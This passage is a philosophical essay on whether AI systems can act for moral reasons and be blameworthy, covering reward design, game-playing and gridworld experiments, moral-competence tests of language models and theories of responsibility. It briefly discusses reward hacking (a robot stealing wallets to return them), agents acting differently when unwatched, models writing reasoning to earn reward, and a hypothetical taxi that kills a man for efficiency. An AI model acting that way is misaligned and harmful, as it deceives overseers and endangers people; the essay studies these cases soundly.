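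If people can value fairness in the way they value coffee, engineers may already have some of what they need to build a moral machine. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help in designing moral AI*, a report on a talk by Haas, suggests that if human morality depends on attributing value, artificial agents might be able to learn it. Haas's *Moral Gridworlds* (2020) proposes simple simulated worlds where a learner has to trade off profit against fair dealing.

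Haas also suggests that psychopathy comes from trouble predicting bad outcomes or learning from them, rather than from a lack of empathy. If so, psychopaths should make poor decisions about money too, and some studies of gambling tasks have found that they do. If she is right, a moral machine might need to learn well from bad results more than it needs to share people's feelings. But many people who gamble badly would never hurt anyone, so this difficulty can't be the whole explanation of psychopathy.

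Valuation is also far too common to amount to moral concern. The cart's critic rates situations as better or worse, and so does a burglar choosing a window. Haas plausibly describes machinery that a moral agent might use, but we still need to know what makes some evaluations moral. Arpaly and Schroeder would answer that moral evaluations concern what is in fact right or good, under suitable concepts.

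### Rewarding a machine for doing right

Designers who reward a machine for moral behaviour, hoping that it will come to care about morality, could easily reward the wrong thing. A robot that earns 1 for every wallet it returns could earn more by stealing wallets and giving them back. A better reward function would subtract 1 when an owner loses a wallet and add 1 when she gets it back. With a discount of 0.99 per step, stealing a wallet and returning it on the next step would then give the robot −1 + 0.99 = −0.01, a small loss.

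Even a good reward function doesn't determine what the robot comes to want. Like the CoinRun system, the robot could learn to pursue something that accompanied the reward, such as the owner's thanks or an engineer's approval. Its designers could test whether it would still put a wallet through the owner's letterbox when nobody was there to thank it or watch. If it did, they could rule out thanks as its goal, but not a simple habit of putting wallets through letterboxes.

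However, a concern isn't worthless just because it came from reward. Parents praise children for honesty, and some of those children grow up to be honest even when honesty puts them at a disadvantage and nobody will ever know. Kant's shopkeeper lacks moral worth because he is aiming at a reward, whereas a machine shaped by reward might not be aiming at it.

The reward theory of desire suggests that the most promising way to take the shortcut is to build a robot that recognises when someone has suffered a loss and computes its own reward from that recognition. According to Arpaly and Schroeder, such a robot could intrinsically want people not to suffer losses, and returning a wallet because of that desire could have moral worth. Anyone who doubted that a robot with a camera could want its pole to stay up will doubt this even more.

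The robot needs the right concept of loss. If it can detect only sad faces, it could satisfy its desire by keeping the owner from finding out that her wallet is gone. To want her not to suffer a loss, it must understand that she has suffered one even if she hasn't noticed, which takes some grasp of property, money and what she was going to do with the money. A language model may represent all of this, but its reward is usually a score calculated outside the model.

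Behaviour may be enough for many purposes. Burr and Keeling point out that people often obey a law because it is the law, without knowing the argument for it, so they can rely on their society's institutions for some of their moral thinking. A robot could likewise follow the rules about lost property without making them its own. Concern for people matters when the rules don't cover a case, such as the address in the violent man's wallet. Moral performance is the ability to give morally appropriate answers, and a 2026 paper in *Nature* argues that tests of language models should look for moral competence as well.

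Rewarding a machine for acting morally also depends on somebody's view of what morality requires, and that view may be wrong. People in Huck's town would have praised him for returning Jim to his owner, just as they would have for returning a wallet. If they had written a moral reward function, it would have rewarded both. A machine that learned only from that function would have no reason to treat Jim differently from the wallet. To do what Huck did, it would need concern for Jim that came from some other source and was strong enough to outweigh what its training had taught it was right.

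## Has any machine been shown to do right for the right reason?

Nobody has yet shown that a machine does right for the right reason, mainly because good behaviour fits so many motives. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a charity volunteer who may care about the community or may only want to impress a date. Suppose the two motives start out equally likely. To use made-up numbers, a volunteer who cares turns up for 95 per cent of his shifts, and one who only wants to impress his date turns up for 90 per cent of the shifts she also works. Seeing him arrive for a shared shift raises the probability that he cares from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent. If she then moves to another branch, a man who only wanted to impress her would turn up 10 per cent of the time, so seeing him still arrive raises the probability to about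 91 per cent.

A test of motive therefore has to change something that matters under one motive but not the other. Removing the volunteer's audience does this. Lengthening the shifts may too, since someone who cares should put up with more hardship. The tester should also change morally irrelevant details, such as the order in which a question lists its options, because a machine whose answer depends on them is not answering on moral grounds alone. The changes also have to be new to the machine, since engineers could train it to pass any particular test.

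### Fair offers in a gridworld

Haas's moral gridworlds (2020), small simulated worlds made of squares, are a theoretical proposal. Her example uses the Ultimatum Game, which economists use to study how people share money. One player receives a sum and offers part of it to another. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often refuse low ones.

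Haas's learner would play repeatedly, without knowing when the interaction will end, and would learn how much profit to give up to be fair. She leans towards a learner that can pursue several objectives at once, partly because somebody might later want to add honesty as an objective alongside money and fairness. The learner would succeed if it made the trade-off as people do. *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, a shorter version of the proposal, describes the aim as building systems that could pass such a test, meaning that a questioner couldn't tell their moral responses from a person's.

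Success in the Ultimatum Game would not show that the learner cared about fairness. Suppose there are 10 coins to divide, and the other player always accepts half but accepts an offer of 2 coins only a quarter of the time. Offering half earns 5 coins, and offering 2 earns an average of 0.25 × 8 = 2, so a learner that wanted only coins would offer half. Researchers could tell it apart from a fair learner by taking away the other player's right to refuse and seeing whether the learner still shared. Haas grants that the game seems to track fairness without explaining how fairness works. Her purpose is to model human moral thinking, and a benchmark of human behaviour is enough for that.

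*Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022) describes an experiment close to this proposal. The researchers trained reinforcement learners to play against a simulated person whose emotional state varied, and the learners adapted their behaviour to that state. If an angry person refuses more offers, a learner that maximises only its own share could also learn to treat that person differently, so the adaptation is not necessarily evidence of tact.

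### Carrying fruit across a desert

Mao, Haas and colleagues tested whether helping persists when the helper has to give up more. They modelled their simulated world on experiments in which toddlers put aside a toy to fetch something for an adult. Red and yellow fruit grow on trees and shrubs. A tall agent can reach and eat all the fruit but can't tell the colours apart. A short agent can eat only yellow fruit and reach only the shrubs, where its attempts to pick fruit fail 70 per cent of the time. The researchers counted it as helping when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked it and dropped it, and the short agent ate it.

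Helping takes time that the tall agent could spend eating. The researchers placed a desert between the yellow fruit and the red, then widened it to make helping take longer.

The tall agent was an actor-critic learner. During training its reward was

r′ = r − β × max(tall − short, 0)

where r is the reward for fruit it has just eaten, and "tall" and "short" are running totals of what each agent has eaten, which fade by 2.5 per cent at every step. The number β sets how much the tall agent loses by being ahead. If a fruit is worth 1, β is 0.75 and neither agent has eaten recently, eating a fruit brings the tall agent 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. On the next step it gets −0.73, and it keeps losing slightly less each time until the gap fades or the short agent eats something.

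Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, with a β of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, in worlds with deserts up to 15 units wide. They used *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which a system with a memory practises many versions of a task and so learns to adapt to new ones without further changes to its weights. They tested the agents with deserts from 0 to 20 units wide, and every width except 0 was new to them. The agent with the highest β consistently helped more than the middle one as the desert grew. The agent with the lowest β gave no help once helping required a sacrifice.

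The ordering is what one would expect if β instils something like concern for the short agent. But an agent might also persist out of habit, whatever the task. Mao and colleagues had therefore set a further condition, that a morally motivated agent should give up morally neutral tasks when they become too demanding. They did not run that comparison, and they say that they cannot yet conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition. They even think the agents would probably still carry fruit across the desert if the short agent were absent and there was no one to help.

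The comparison would still not show whether the tall agent cared about the short agent or about equality. The reward penalises the tall agent for being ahead, so it could have learned to prefer equality, and it could reduce the penalty by eating less itself. One way to test this would be to let the short agent get ahead and then go hungry. The reward formula would give the tall agent no reason to help, but concern for the short agent would. The experiment also never varied whether anyone was watching.

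### Moral theories as reward functions

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi gave learners rewards based on different moral theories and made them play against each other. One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. So each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does.

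A selfish learner received these payoffs as its reward. The others received something else:

- The utilitarian learner received the sum of both players' payoffs.
- The deontological learner, which was meant to follow a rule, received −5 for defecting against an opponent who had cooperated in the round before, and 0 otherwise.
- The equality learner received 1 − |own payoff − other's payoff| / (own payoff + other's payoff).
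- The kindness learner received 5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting.

The utilitarian learner's reward is 6 if both players cooperate, 5 if one does and 4 if neither does, so cooperating earns it 1 more than defecting, whatever the other player does. The equality learner's reward is 1 if both cooperate or both defect, and 0.4 if only one defects.

Each pair played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. By the end, the selfish learner defected against everyone. The utilitarian, deontological and kindness learners always cooperated, and the selfish learner exploited them every time. The equality learner defected against the selfish one, but when two equality learners played each other, both ended up defecting in half of the runs. With much longer training, they slowly came to cooperate. Another learner, which weighted equality and kindness equally, behaved just like the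 kindness learner.

Tennant and colleagues say that these are very simplified forms of ethical systems. Three different rewards also produced the same conduct, so nobody could tell from the conduct which reward had shaped a given learner. The kindness learner observes only the two players' last moves, and its reward does not depend on what the other player gets. If cooperating began to hurt the other player, the learner's reward would still be 5, and nothing in its training would lead it to stop.

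### Moral rewards for a language model

The same group later trained a small language model, a version of Google's Gemma 2, with rewards of this kind. The model read a table of payoffs and both players' previous moves, and had to answer "action1" or "action2". The researchers avoided the words "cooperate" and "prisoner's dilemma" so that the model couldn't just recall what people had written about the game. One version of the model lost 3 points of reward for defecting against a player who had just cooperated. Another received the two players' total payoff as its reward. Most of the reported tests used models trained against an opponent that copied the model's last move.

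The model trained on the rule almost entirely stopped breaking it. When the researchers first trained a model to earn points for itself and switched halfway to a moral reward, it partly unlearned its selfish strategy. They then tested the models on four other games, with new names for the actions. The model trained on the rule still almost never defected against a cooperator. The model trained on total payoff cooperated nearly all the time in every game, including one where a higher total required defecting.

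We can learn more from that failure than from the successes. In training, cooperating had always gone with a high total, just as the coin in CoinRun had always been at the end of the level. When cooperating no longer went with a high total, the model kept cooperating, so it had not learned to aim at the players' joint benefit. The researchers also consider a more mundane explanation, that the model may have been unable to take its opponent's last move into account. In another check, the model's behaviour changed when they swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2". They concluded that it had learned fixed meanings for the two words and couldn't reason with those meanings reversed. When they used the same words in unrelated requests with no payoffs, the trained models often answered in the pattern they had learned from the game.

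*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the long training and the similarity between the training and test games make it hard to prove that the moral strategy generalised. It also criticises this kind of training because the reward is based only on the model's output, not on how the model reached its decision, and it proposes rewarding the reasoning too. That might help, but a model could learn to write whatever reasoning earns the reward.

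*Pedagogical Games* partly answers the objection about similarity. It reports that a language model trained only on numerical games, without any moral language, took up to 35 per cent fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only with repeated public goods games, in which several players decide how much to put into a shared pot, and not with two-player games of reciprocity. The games also had to suit the model's ability. The training evidently carried over, but the model could have learned either concern for others or a general habit of going along with them. Asking it to help with a fraud would distinguish the two, because a merely cooperative model would agree.

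Nor does a model need a moral reward to make the choices that a moral player would make. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), the researchers calculated the best choices for such a player and trained GPT-4o to copy them. Their moral player comes from an economic model called *homo moralis*, who gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way:

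(1 − κ) × (payoff given what the other player does) + κ × (payoff if both did as I do)

In Tennant's first prisoner's dilemma, this player cooperates whenever κ is above a half. Against a defector, for instance, cooperating is worth (1 − κ) + 3κ = 1 + 2κ, and defecting is worth 2. A model that has learned to imitate such choices may appear to work out what would happen if everyone behaved that way, even though it was trained only on the choices themselves.

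Models without special moral training also behave differently from each other in these games. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested several in dilemmas with a moral setting. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o stayed fairly cooperative overall, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 cooperated little, whatever the opponent. Claude also came to defect against opponents who always defected. A person might do the same because a partner who breaks a contract has lost the right to have it honoured, or simply to avoid losing money, and the moves would be identical.

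### When wrongdoing scores points

Games with a story give an agent more ways to do wrong. In 2023, Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games in which wrongdoing can help a player win. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe and build on it in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*. The benchmark contains more than 572,000 scenes, with labels for choices that involve, for example, deception, killing, stealing or seeking power.

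Mujtaba and colleagues ran several agents on ten of the games and scaled the counts of ethical violations so that an agent choosing at random had 100. An agent trained by reinforcement to collect points averaged 29.7 points, against 12.0 for the random agent, but its violations came to 162. Pan and colleagues had proposed an "artificial conscience" for such agents, in which a separate language model predicts how harmful each action is. If the prediction passes a threshold, the training procedure subtracts a penalty from the action's estimated value. With this addition, the agent still averaged 27.7 points, and its violations fell to 106.

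Mujtaba and colleagues' own method leaves the trained agent as it is and corrects it during play. Classifiers estimate which actions involve a given wrong, and the program mixes their preferences with the agent's:

P(action) = (1 − α) × P(agent) + α × P(classifier)

If the agent would kill a prisoner with a probability of 0.9, the classifier's figure is 0.1 and α is 0.5, the new probability is 0.5. When α is 1, the classifier alone determines every choice. With a classifier for killing, this setting reduced killings to about half the random agent's number. But across the different classifiers, it also reduced the average score to 11.9 points, about what the random agent earned.

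The random agent has no morals, yet it did much less wrong than the agent trained for points. Mujtaba and colleagues also tried Llama 2, an old, small language model, and instructed it to behave ethically. It scored 97 for violations but collected only 12.4 points, so it may have done little harm mainly because it achieved little. A low count of violations can't show concern for the characters in a story unless the agent is also good at achieving its goals.

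Steering illustrates the difference between recognising a wrong and caring about it. One setting in Mujtaba and colleagues' formula determines whether the agent is steered away from killing or towards it. If somebody changed that setting from 0 to 1, the classifier would recognise killing just as well, but it would push the agent to kill.

### Competence and the expected answer

Language models are trained on a great deal of moral argument, so a good answer from one is even weaker evidence that it does right for the right reason than a good deed by a game-playing agent. A model may reproduce what moral reasoning looks like without doing any, which Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others called the facsimile problem in *Nature* in 2026. A morally competent model, in their sense, would give appropriate answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate. They point to two further difficulties.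 Moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, some of them not moral, and people in different societies disagree, so there is no single set of correct answers for a system used all over the world.

Haas and colleagues recommend adversarial tests to expose imitation and confirmatory tests to find positive evidence of competence. An adversarial test might describe the runaway trolley but mention in passing that the five figures on the track are shop dummies. A model that repeats the familiar answer will divert the trolley and kill a real person. A confirmatory test might change one fact that matters, such as whether a patient agreed to an operation, and check that the verdict and the reasons given for it change together.

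There is also a practical motive for this. The paper argues that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep behaving well at scale, in cases nobody has tested. UAB, the university of one of the paper's authors, gives the example of a model that decides how to allocate organs for transplant.

Many existing tests can't even establish what a model's verdicts are. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined earlier work that asked models to choose between two moral cases. They found that changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter the answers, and that biases in how the options were presented had distorted the earlier results. Suppose a model picks the first case 80 per cent of the time, whatever the case contains. If researchers always put saving the pedestrians first, the model will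 seem to favour pedestrians by four to one. That preference will vanish if they put it first half of the time. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld. Newer models may be steadier, and people's moral judgements also shift with order and wording, but a change of label is not a moral reason to change a verdict.

A model that reaches the same verdict every time may still do so for the wrong reasons. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on testing models' ethical competence and found too much emphasis on whether the verdict was correct. They want tests of the quality and consistency of the reasoning. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) test whether models pick out what is morally important in a situation, as the finder of the violent man's wallet would have needed to do.

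Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in *MoReBench*, likewise score the steps of a model's moral reasoning as well as its conclusion. They also state at the outset that such systems do not fundamentally understand the values people see in them, though this is one of the things tests should be used to determine. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* points out that tests define moral competence differently and lead to different conclusions about what models can do, so better tests alone will not produce agreement.

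Scoring the reasoning has its own weakness, because the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its answer. Behaviour and text can't settle whether they were, but experiments on the network's internals might. Researchers could keep the wording of a case the same, alter a language model's representation of the patient's pain, as Mini and colleagues altered their simulated mouse's representation of cheese, and see whether the verdict changes. If it did, that representation would be part of what produced the verdict. The model might still take pain into account only because people approve of answers that do, as Kant's shopkeeper charges fair prices only because it is good for business. To test for this, the researchers would also have to give the model a case in which the answer people approve of leaves the patient suffering.

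## Does wanting an outcome make a system responsible for bringing it about?

A machine could deserve blame even if no machine has ever earned credit, because nobody has to care about people in order to harm them. Some philosophers think that failing to care is itself enough for blame. If they are right, a reward learner that wants something, and hurts people in getting it, might already qualify. The argument has three premises:

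1. Some reward learners have intrinsic desires.
2. An agent is blameworthy for a harmful action that expresses ill will or indifference towards others.
3. Ill will is an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad, and indifference is the lack of an intrinsic desire for what is right or good.

So a reward learner whose harmful action expresses ill will or indifference is blameworthy.

The first premise depends on the reward theory of desire, and even then it holds most clearly for learners whose own representations help produce their reward. The second comes from a tradition that P. F. Strawson began in 1962, in which praise and blame respond to an agent's *quality of will*, the good will, ill will or indifference that an action expresses. If a woman steps on your foot to hurt you, you will think her cruel, but you have no complaint against her if somebody pushed her, even though the pain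 may be the same. The third premise is the counterpart of Arpaly and Schroeder's account of moral worth. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they explain virtue in the same terms, as having a significant amount of good will and no ill will.

### Two taxi drivers

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, defend the argument with two examples. Travis, a human taxi driver, cares only about profit. Driving down a narrow lane at night, he sees a man lying in the road. Travis can't drive round the man, stopping or turning back would take time, and nobody is watching, so he runs him over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi with the same aim. It detects the man, calculates that running him over is the most efficient option, and does so. Travis is plainly ruthless, and Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber is literally ruthless too.

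Tesber compares the fares it would lose by stopping with the expected fine for running the man over, and gives no weight to the man's life. Suppose stopping would lose it 20 in fares, and running him over carries a 1 per cent chance of a fine of 1,000. The expected fine is 10, so Tesber drives on. If a street lamp raised the chance of being caught to 3 per cent, the expected fine would be 30 and Tesber would stop.

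Altehenger and colleagues have a mild kind of blame in mind, which philosophers call blameworthiness in the *attributability* sense. They mean that it is fitting to attribute a bad quality, such as ruthlessness, to Tesber because of what it did, and to disapprove. This doesn't imply that Tesber deserves punishment or has to justify itself, or that anyone must be angry. They extend the account to good will, which a healthcare robot would show to some degree if it relieved suffering because it intrinsically wanted to.

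If engineers froze Tesber's weights and deleted its critic before putting it on the road, then on the reward theory it would stop wanting profit, just as the cart would stop wanting anything. The first premise would then be false, but Tesber would still run the man over. It seems wrong that a routine engineering step could make Tesber blameless. Altehenger and colleagues can avoid this by relying on the action theory, since Tesber would still be disposed to do whatever it represented as profitable. They would then have to accept that theory's problems, including Radioman.

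The choice between theories of desire can also affect how much blame an agent deserves. Arpaly and Schroeder excuse addicts on the ground that their cravings are out of proportion to their desires. This excuse depends on tying desire to the reward received, because addictive drugs make the brain's reward system keep predicting more reward than they deliver. Pober replies that if desires are predictions of reward, the excess is part of the desire and the excuse fails, though addicts may have other excuses. The same difference would arise for a taxi that chose by comparing value estimates. If its estimate for jumping a red light were 9 and the reward only 3, jumping the light would express a much stronger desire on Pober's theory than on Arpaly and Schroeder's.

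### The cart that cares about nobody

The pole-balancing cart has no desire to avoid hurting people. If a child puts a finger on the track, the cart may run over it while catching the pole. A cart that strongly wanted not to hurt anyone, and knew the finger was there, would stop. The second and third premises therefore seem to imply that a cart that doesn't stop acts from indifference. Yet nobody would call it callous, any more than they would a falling branch.

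Altehenger and colleagues have a condition that might exclude it. The lack of a good desire must *explain* the action, and an absence explains something only if the missing thing could fairly easily have been there. In an example they borrow from Arpaly and Schroeder, we can say that crops failed because the rain didn't come. The crops would also have survived if aliens had given eternal life to every creature on Earth, but the absence of that gift doesn't explain why the crops died. According to Altehenger and colleagues, a toddler or a dog could not easily have had a desire to avoid killing, so the lack of that desire doesn't explain the harm they do. Tesber could easily have had it, because a programmer could have installed it or Tesber could have learned it.

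This probably excuses the cart, because the four numbers it receives as input contain no information about fingers. To give it a desire not to crush them, engineers would have to add a camera, a way of recognising people and a new source of reward, which amounts to building a different machine.

But the condition makes blame depend on how easy a system is to alter. If two taxis run the same program, but one accepts updates and the other has its program fixed permanently in a chip, the second could less easily have had a better desire. It is hard to see why that would make it less ruthless when both run people over. One could answer that the second taxi's designers might have chosen differently before they made the chip. But by that standard, the cart's designers might also have given it a camera. The condition also implies that if someone invented a pill that gave toddlers a lasting concern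 for human life, toddlers who hadn't taken it would become blameworthy.

Altehenger and colleagues also answer that it wouldn't matter much if toddlers and animals were blameworthy, because this kind of blame licenses no harsh treatment. That makes their conclusion easier to accept but less interesting. If even a rattlesnake could be blameworthy in this sense, Tesber's being blameworthy would be little evidence that it resembles Travis.

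A better explanation of why the cart isn't callous is that callousness involves disregarding somebody. Travis saw the man and drove on, whereas the cart has no representation of the child, so it cannot disregard the child. This suggests the argument needs a further premise about what the agent knows.

### Knowing what one is doing

Ignorance often excuses people. A nurse who injects a patient with the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle isn't to blame unless she should have noticed. Whether Tesber has a similar excuse depends on what it detected. If it represented only an obstacle 1.8 metres long that wouldn't damage the car, then it didn't know it was killing anyone. If it represented a living man who would die, its case is much closer to Travis's.

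Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, argue that the standard requirements of knowledge and control do not in principle rule out responsible machines. They think the difficulty is a more specific requirement, that responsible agents be aware of their actions as their own. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realized that he was the one making the mess. He had known all along that some shopper was spilling sugar, but he stopped to fix the bag only when he could think "I am doing it". Philosophers disagree about whether a thought of this kind requires consciousness.

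The simple cart fails even the ordinary requirement of knowledge because it is model-free. The model-based robot that fetched coffee does better, and a more complex version could represent that going through the left-hand door would knock somebody over. To know that this was harmful, it would also need to represent what a fall does to a person.

A language model has much more of this knowledge. It can describe what happens to a pedestrian hit by a car, and why a patient might want a diagnosis kept private. When it works as a coding agent, the text it reads usually includes the commands it has given, so it can tell which files it deleted. This record might be no better than Perry's trail of sugar, which showed only what some agent did. But if the agent gives its own deletions a special role, for example by checking its earlier commands before trying to repair the damage, that role does at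 least part of what the first-person thought did for Perry.

### Responding to moral reasons

The best-known account of the control that responsibility requires is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They say that the process behind an action, such as deliberation or habit, must be the agent's own and must be "moderately" responsive to reasons. Moderate responsiveness requires that the agent be able to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense. The agent must also be capable of acting on a good reason to do otherwise, but one possible case is enough to establish that. So a driver who passes injured cyclists every day, knowing that she should stop, is still responsible if there is some situation in which the same way of deciding would lead her to stop because she should.

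By this test, Travis is responsible if he can see that the man's life is a reason to stop and drives on regardless. Tesber also responds to reasons, since it would stop to avoid a likely fine. But if its program can't treat the man's life as a reason to stop, it doesn't respond to moral reasons, and on this account it isn't responsible. The two drivers therefore get different verdicts, although neither cares about the man.

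Altehenger and colleagues would not accept this as an excuse. They point out that several prominent philosophers hold psychopaths blameworthy in the attributability sense, even though some psychopaths may be unable to appreciate moral reasons. So the disagreement is about whether this inability excuses an agent or is itself the fault. We can rarely tell whether a person who ignores a moral reason is unable to appreciate it or unwilling to consider it, but engineers could find out in Tesber's case. If they found no way for the man's life to enter its calculations, "ruthless" would be a useful warning about how Tesber drives, but it would not describe a response to the man.

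The cart has no moral reasons to respond to. Language models are harder to judge. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) divides responsiveness to moral reasons into noticing morally relevant facts, counting them for or against an action, and changing one's decision accordingly. In one of Semler's examples, Aleks can take a short way home that will injure a bystander or a longer way that will injure nobody. He could notice the bystander without counting the injury as a reason to take the longer way. He could also know that injuries count but fail to notice this one, perhaps because he is bad at reading faces.

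A language model can pick out the bystander in writing, say that the injury counts against the short way, and recommend the long one. But Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense, and some models have changed their verdicts when researchers merely relabelled the options. It is also unclear whether a model that recognises a reason in a moral puzzle will recognise the same reason three hours into a programming task. The process that produces the harmful action has to respond to reasons, so researchers would need to test it during such tasks.

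Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the process be the agent's own is also a problem for machines. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argues that reward learners cannot be truly responsible, because someone or something else fixed their aims in advance.

### Answering for oneself

When someone harms us, we often ask "Why did you do that?" and expect an answer. Some philosophers think being responsible means being open to this question. Maximilian Kiener describes this kind of responsibility as an obligation to explain and justify what one has done, and Daniel Tigard has argued that machines can be blameworthy in a related sense.

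The cart can't explain its push. An engineer could do so by tracing the numbers, but the explanation would be the engineer's. A language model can produce an explanation, an apology and a promise to do better, but these amount to less than they appear to, partly because the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the model's action. A person who promises to be more careful can be held to it next week, whereas a promise from a model with frozen weights can affect its behaviour only while the promise remains in the text it is processing. Unless somebody stores that text and supplies it again, the promise will have no effect on the next conversation.

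It is also hard to say what should answer for the harm. The same weights may be running in thousands of conversations at once, and the one in which the harm occurred may have ended before anyone noticed. Investigators could show the record to a fresh copy and ask why it acted as it did. Its answer might be informative, but the copy would be explaining a record it had just read. An agent with a lasting memory that carried its commitments from one task to the next and acted on them would come closer to answering for its own actions.

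### Moral zombies

Many people will think all these machines lack something more basic, because they feel nothing. Véliz (2021) turns this into an argument in *Moral zombies*. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a person that behaves exactly like one but has no experience. A *moral* zombie would donate to charity, break promises and insult people just as we do, without ever feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms already resemble such creatures in a limited way, because they have no experience and make decisions about hiring and prison that people used to make.

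Véliz argues that a moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, which requires understanding what it means to hurt someone, and caring. Both require having felt something. If you ask a zombie to get off your foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves, it is doubtful that your pain was its reason, since it has no idea what pain is. At most, she says, a machine's "values" are items on a list with numbers attached. In her words, "entities that do not feel cannot value". She doesn't require anyone to have felt every kind of pain. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour because he knows what some pains are like.

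Véliz also argues that a machine without feeling would have to rely on substitutes for moral reasons. A programmer might tell it not to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer, but vaccinating children makes them cry. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but other cases would then need their own exceptions. James Moor distinguished machines that can identify ethical problems and work out solutions from those that can also feel and choose freely. Véliz concludes that the first category is empty, because nothing could identify ethical problems and work out solutions without sentience.

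Some of Véliz's claims fit older systems best. She writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. A user can now tell a language model that its plan would expose somebody's medical history, and the model may change the plan. Véliz could say that this is only a new input producing a new output. But the model can do this even if nobody wrote a rule for the case, so her argument has to rest on algorithms' lack of feeling rather than on the rigidity of programs.

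Semler replies to Véliz by imagining a team of philosophers and engineers who give a robot every capacity a moral agent needs except consciousness. The robot would know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they act and that causing it is usually wrong. It would lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like, and Semler argues that it could know its obligations without that. We often think about other people's pain in the same third-person way. We can also understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we have no idea what its suffering is like.

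Experience can even be a poor guide. Having been a little sad doesn't give someone an understanding of depression, and a depressed friend might resent the suggestion that it does. If Semler's robot hurt somebody, could explain why this was wrong and offered to pay for the treatment, it isn't clear why its lack of feeling should excuse it. Véliz cites psychopaths as intelligent people who can't appreciate morality, but Semler suggests that they might simply be bad moral agents, or might have other deficits in governing themselves.

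Semler admits that everyone in these examples has felt something, so the examples don't show that a creature with no feelings could understand morality. This makes the octopus a weak example, since we probably recognise that its suffering matters because we have suffered ourselves. But Véliz still has to explain what a little experience adds. It can't be much information about other people's pain, because you learn very little about grief from having a toothache.

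Consciousness most plausibly adds a motive. Véliz describes her view as Humean, after David Hume, who held that beliefs alone don't move people to act. A zombie might know everything about the pain in your foot and not be moved by it. Semler replies that a machine without consciousness could still *desire* other people to be well off, and act on that desire. The action theory and the reward theory both allow this. On Smithies's theory, a creature that feels no pleasure or displeasure wants nothing, so the machine would have no such desire. Someone who accepts the reward theory therefore has little reason to accept Véliz's claim about motives, while someone who ties desire to pleasure will reject the first premise of the argument for blaming machines.

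Altehenger and colleagues choose their account of blame with this in mind. They set aside accounts such as David Shoemaker's, which understands caring as a disposition to have certain emotions, and T. M. Scanlon's, which connects quality of will with an agent's judgements about reasons, because they don't want to claim that machines have emotions or make such judgements. On Shoemaker's account, neither the cart nor a language model can care about anybody unless it has emotions. On Scanlon's, a language model would be a better candidate than the cart if what it writes about reasons reflects judgements it really makes.

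### Responsibility without a mind like ours

Other philosophers think it is a mistake to begin with human minds. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that artificial systems can be moral agents without having minds, a view they called "mind-less morality". On their account, an agent interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Such an agent is *accountable* for an action if it is the source of that action, but being *responsible* also requires the right intentional states. A cart that was still learning and was heavy enough to break a child's finger could be accountable in this sense without having a mind.

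Véliz objects that acting without human help is no sign of agency, since tornadoes do it too. She also thinks that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as a fitting target of praise or blame. Tornadoes don't learn from what they do, so they fail Floridi and Sanders's third condition, but her second objection is stronger. Floridi and Sanders use "accountability" for something close to what most people would call causing the harm. We can usefully identify a program as the source of a harm, and correct it or switch it off, without first settling whether it has a mind. But that doesn't make the program blameworthy, and Floridi and Sanders don't claim that it does.

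Christian List made a more demanding proposal in 2021, based on a comparison with corporations. A mining company has no feelings of its own, but it has records and forecasts that work like beliefs, targets that work like desires, and procedures for pursuing the targets in light of the forecasts. Altehenger and Menges (2024) report in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* that these are List's three conditions for being an agent. To be responsible as well, an agent must be able to judge its options morally and respond to those judgements, have the information it needs to judge them, and control what it does. List sees no reason why a machine could not meet these conditions if a company can.

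The comparison with companies is a good answer to anyone who thinks that responsibility always belongs to a single conscious mind. But as Semler notes, a company contains conscious people. When a mine poisons a river, some director can grasp what it would be like to live downstream, and can vote to stop or resign. So someone who believes that responsibility requires feeling could accept that companies are responsible and still deny that machines are. The cart fails List's conditions in any case because it can't make moral judgments. A language model might meet them if its moral judgments were stable and guided its actions.

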